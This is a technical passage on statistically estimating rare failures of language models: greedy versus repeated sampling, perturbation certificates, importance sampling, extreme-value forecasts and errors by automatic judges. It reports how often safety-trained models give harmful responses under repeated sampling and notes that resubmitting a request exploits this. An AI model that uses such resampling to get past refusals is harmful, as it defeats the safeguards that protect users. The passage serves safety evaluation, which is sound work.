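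Greedy decoding can also make A much worse. Suppose that, on every prompt, all failing responses start with the same token, which has a probability of 1%, and harmless responses start with one of 198 other tokens, each with a probability of 0.5%. Greedy decoding then fails on every prompt, because it always picks the most likely token.

Real models show part of model A's pattern. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests from a standard benchmark. An automatic judge scored the responses.

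| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with greedy decoding does not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, but repeated sampling does. Which column matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who can submit the same request many times benefits from failures like A's but gains nothing from repetition against B.

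Random responses also make it harder to tell whether a change in wording had any effect. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, two responses to the same prompt differ 48% of the time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore compares the distributions of responses before and after a change, rather than single responses.

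### Random changes of format and spelling

Zhou and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy caused by harmless changes to a prompt. They tested base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 perturbations of each example. In the main experiments, they took the option with the highest first-token logit as the model's answer, so all the randomness comes from the perturbations rather than from sampling.

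They report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes. Format changes lowered it by an average of 26.2% of its original value for Llama, 17.9% for Qwen and 16.7% for Olmo. Text changes lowered it by 21.3% for Llama, 2.8% for Qwen and 26.9% for Olmo.

These averages cover only tasks on which perturbations reduced accuracy by more than 1% and the model scored at least 70% on unchanged prompts. For Llama and format changes, the paper also lists results for other tasks. Llama lost an average of 22.9 percentage points on the six selected tasks but only 6.4 points on all 24, and its accuracy rose on eight of the 24. It lost 55 points on one question-answering task, but the selected averages overstate how common such severe losses are.

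Random pixel noise rarely causes this much damage, because thousands of small independent changes mostly cancel. Zhou and colleagues found that the features a language model uses for one of these tasks vary mainly along four or five directions, so changes can cancel much less. The perturbations also shift the average output in a consistent direction, so the researchers estimate this shift and subtract it from the logits, which they call debiasing.

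*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average performance are also more stable when their style changes. Part of this relation could be automatic, because performance has little room to vary when almost every answer is correct.

### A certificate based on the margin

Zhou and colleagues also certify individual examples. Let m be the margin of the correct answer over its strongest rival, and let S be the random change in that margin caused by a perturbation, with mean s̄ and variance v. The model fails when m + S ≤ 0. If the average perturbed margin m + s̄ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

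$$\mathbb{P}\big[m+S\le 0\big]\;\le\;\frac{v}{(m+\bar s)^2}.$$

The allowed failure probability is φ = 0.1, which plays the role of the tolerance ρ. By this inequality, the average perturbed margin must be at least √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a normal distribution, 1.28 standard deviations would be enough.

The paper's main theorem uses other inequalities that rely on a limit c on the size of the margin change. Its version of Hoeffding's inequality requires m + s̄ ≥ 2.15c at φ = 0.1, even in the most favorable case. Since s̄ cannot exceed c, the original margin m must be at least 1.15c. But if m is larger than c, no change within the limit can cause a failure. At this tolerance, the probabilistic certificate is therefore harder to obtain than a worst-case one over the same range. The theorem's alternative, Bernstein's inequality, requires m +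 s̄ to be at least 3.07c.

These are the average shares of examples certified at φ = 0.1:

| Perturbation | Model | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Chebyshev after debiasing | Hoeffding after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 7.9% | 0% | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| | Olmo | 8.9% | 3.9% | 36.4% | 17.0% |
| | Qwen | 9.4% | 0% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Text | Llama | 20.7% | 4.8% | 29.5% | 6.2% |
| | Olmo | 8.8% | 2.7% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
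| | Qwen | 32.4% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |

Accuracy on perturbed versions of the certified examples was close to 100%, so the certificates held in practice. But many robust examples probably go uncertified. Simply counting failures would be a less demanding test, because 29 random perturbations without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10%. One aim of the theory is to avoid such extra runs, but the experiments still use half of each example's perturbations to estimate the range of the margin change.

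A second certificate covers new examples from the same task. If a share ŝ of n examples is certified, then with probability at least 1 − ψ over the choice of examples,

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{correct under a random perturbation}]\;\ge\;(1-\varphi)\left(\hat s-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2n}}\right).$$

This is the earlier bound mean PR ≥ (1 − ρ) · ProbAcc(ρ) with an allowance for sampling error. The experiments set aside 15% of the 200 examples for this step, so n = 30. With ψ = 0.05, the allowance is 25 percentage points, so the guarantee could not exceed 68% even if every example were certified. For Qwen under format changes, the average Chebyshev guarantee is 2.0% before debiasing and 37.9% after.

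### Worst-case measures for text

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes one of his measures as the expected probability that a decision survives small changes to the prompt. The formula, however, defines a worst-case measure. With h for the decision under a fixed decoding rule and B_ε(x) for the prompts within distance ε of x, it is

$$R_{\text{class}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x)\ne h(x')\big]\Big].$$

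A prompt scores zero if even one of a million variations changes the decision. The average case appears in a separate quantity, the vulnerability V(h), which is the probability of an undesirable output when the changes to the prompt come from a fixed distribution. Maloyan proves that

$$V(h)\;\le\;1-R_{\text{class}}(h)$$

if all the changes stay within distance ε and unchanged prompts never give undesirable outputs. This is the text version of the rule that adversarial accuracy cannot exceed noise accuracy. If a share β of unchanged prompts already gives undesirable outputs, the right-hand side increases by β. For example, R_class = 0.9 and β = 0.02 limit the vulnerability to 12%.

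Computing R_class requires a search over all the variations. Maloyan also gives an upper bound that needs no search. It equals 1 minus the probability that two independently drawn prompts lie within ε of each other and get different decisions. For ordinary text, this bound is nearly always too close to 1 to be useful, because two independent prompts are rarely just a few edits apart. Random pairs of photographs are also rarely close enough for such a bound to be useful.

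For free-form responses, he compares next-token probabilities instead of decisions. The tester fixes a reference response to x, usually the greedy one. At each of its T tokens, the tester computes the model's next-token distribution twice, once after x and once after a variation x′, with the same earlier tokens of the reference response in both cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, measures the difference. With D_JS for this divergence and p_t for the distribution at token t, the score is

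$$R_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t(\cdot\,|\,x),\,p_t(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)\Big].$$

The average over tokens can hide an important change. Suppose a variation makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. If its prediction changes completely at the first of 200 tokens but matches at the rest, once it has to continue the reference answer, the score falls only from 1 to 0.995. Maloyan notes that bounding vulnerability in terms of R_stab remains an open problem.

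### Certificates over a prompt distribution

To certify the overall failure rate, Chaudhary and colleagues draw N independent prompts from the chosen distribution, get a response to each and count the acceptable ones. The exact binomial method used earlier for images then gives a confidence interval. One response per prompt is enough because each prompt-response pair is an independent draw. The method treats the model as a black box, so it also works for commercial models.

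Earlier certificates of this kind covered bias, reading comprehension, harm in long conversations and an agent's choice of tools. Using Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gives unsafe or incorrect responses with at least 90% probability in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Each result applies only to the distribution the tester specified, so a different distribution of rainy scenes could give a different figure.

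The guarantee also depends on the draws being independent. Suppose a tester samples 100 prompts and takes 100 responses to each from model B, which always fails on 1% of prompts. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 prompts causes a failure and all 10,000 responses look fine. If the tester treated those responses as independent draws, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the true rate. Drawing 10,000 different prompts would almost certainly reveal the failures. The same problem can arise in tests that use many variations of a few base prompts.

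Certifying F(ρ), the share of prompts whose failure rate r(x) is above ρ, also requires knowing r(x) for each sampled prompt. Sampling responses works poorly for this when failures are rare, because the lower confidence limit on r(x) is zero if no sampled response fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is typical for safety-trained models. Its method steers generation toward harmful outputs, which gives a higher lower bound that is still rigorous.

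*BEAVER* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a given rule. A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any given response. The total probability of the responses known to satisfy the rule is the lower bound, and adding the probability of all unresolved responses gives the upper bound. BEAVER calls a prompt risky if its probability of compliance is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the method must resolve more responses before it can determine whether the prompt is risky.

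Chaudhary and colleagues combine BEAVER with random sampling of prompts. The verifier accounts for the randomness of the responses, and the binomial interval for the choice of prompts. In a privacy test, they report with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts are drawn from an adversarial distribution.

### Rare failures at a large scale

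A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 failures in a million requests, but a test with 1,000 independent prompts would have no failures 90% of the time. Even at a rate of one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million independent requests.

Angell and colleagues estimate small failure rates with importance sampling, drawing responses from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often. Let M(o | x) be the probability that the original model gives response o, and Q(o | x) the probability that the modified copy does. From k responses by the copy, the estimate is

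$$\hat r(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{M(o_i\,|\,x)}{Q(o_i\,|\,x)}\,J(x,o_i).$$

The ratio can become extremely large because it is a product over all the tokens. Angell and colleagues limit it by mixing the copy's token probabilities with the original model's and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. With an equal mixture, each token can at most double the ratio. For a 100-token response, the limit would be 2¹⁰⁰, but switching back after ten tokens lowers it to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

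They report that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and can estimate failure rates near 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 plain samples would include a failure only 5% of the time. However, their reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per request. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, that many samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time, so the comparison is much weaker evidence at the lowest rates than at higher ones.

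They also found that harmless rewording can change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the failure rate when a user phrases the same request differently.

Eshra and colleagues search over prompts instead, using the splitting method described earlier for images. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they started with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They changed the prompts behind these responses in small random steps, keeping only changes whose responses still had at least that many tokens. They then raised the threshold to 1,719 and later 8,118 tokens, each time keeping the longest tenth of the responses. In the last round, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability that a random prompt produces a response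 this long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.034%.

This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found one or two failures in that many. GPT-5.4 had an estimated rate of 1.3% at its highest reasoning setting. The figure for Claude also reflects its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts. In four settings where plain sampling could check the estimates, the averages of repeated runs agreed with its results. Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

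A developer who wants to fix a rare failure also needs realistic examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating such examples, using behaviors that a text-matching rule can recognize. No earlier training method beats a simple baseline, which collects true examples by plain sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. For a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the baseline must sample 10,000 responses on average to find each training example.

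### Forecasting from small samples

An evaluation may contain no prompt as bad as the worst one that users will send. Jones and colleagues try to predict that prompt's failure rate from the most harmful prompts in a small sample. Let Q(n) be the failure rate that one prompt in n exceeds. They convert each failure rate r into a score, −ln(−ln r), and use a result from extreme value theory that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is often close to a straight line for the highest scores. This implies

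$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where C and k come from a line fitted to the ten highest scores.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 0.034% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1.8%. Then −ln Q falls from 8 to 4, so a tenfold increase in n halves it. The forecast for −ln Q is 2 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure rates of 13.5% and 36.8%. A test of 1,000 prompts might find no failure rate above 2%, even though the worst of the next 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail on roughly a third of tries.

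In tests on Claude models from 2024, forecasts for the worst of up to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a single curve to all the prompts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because a single run of the model can compute it. They drew the evaluation prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which the forecast does not cover. Angell and colleagues later applied extreme value theory to sampled failure rates and could predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests without relying on one specific text.

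### Errors by the judge

All these estimates treat the judge as correct. Suppose instead that it recognizes a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses. The measured failure rate is then

$$q=s\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is r = 0.0001, and the judge flags a fraction s = 0.9 of failures and f = 0.001 of harmless responses. Among a million responses, about 100 are failures. The judge flags about 90 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless responses. The measured failure rate is therefore 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%, even though the judge correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless responses. Sampling more responses would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

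If the tester knew s and f exactly, solving the equation for r would correct the error:

$$r=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

But when f is ten times as large as r, a small error in f causes a large error in the result. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.00001, a tenth of the true failure rate, the tester would need about ten million harmless responses with reliable labels. The uncertainty in f therefore sets a practical lower limit on the failure rates that an automatic judge can measure by itself.

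Checking the flagged responses by hand takes much less work. In the example, people would read about 1,090 responses and keep the 90 true failures. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the ten failures the judge missed among nearly a million unflagged responses. If people read 3,000 of those and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.1% of unflagged responses are failures, ten times the true overall rate.

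Counting prompts with at least one failure is even more sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of completely safe prompts would have at least one flagged response after 10,000 responses each, the number used in the tests by Angell and colleagues. They found flagged responses to 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 if the rate is the same for every request. The rate could be higher for the other models, whose responses differ. Importance sampling and plain sampling use the same judge, so their agreement does not test the judge's accuracy.

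A fixed rule avoids most of these errors. A program can count 20,000 tokens or match a regular expression without mistakes, so very low rates can be measured with enough samples. But such rules work only for behaviors that are simple to describe. Deciding whether a response gives usable help with a crime, for example, still requires judging what the response means.
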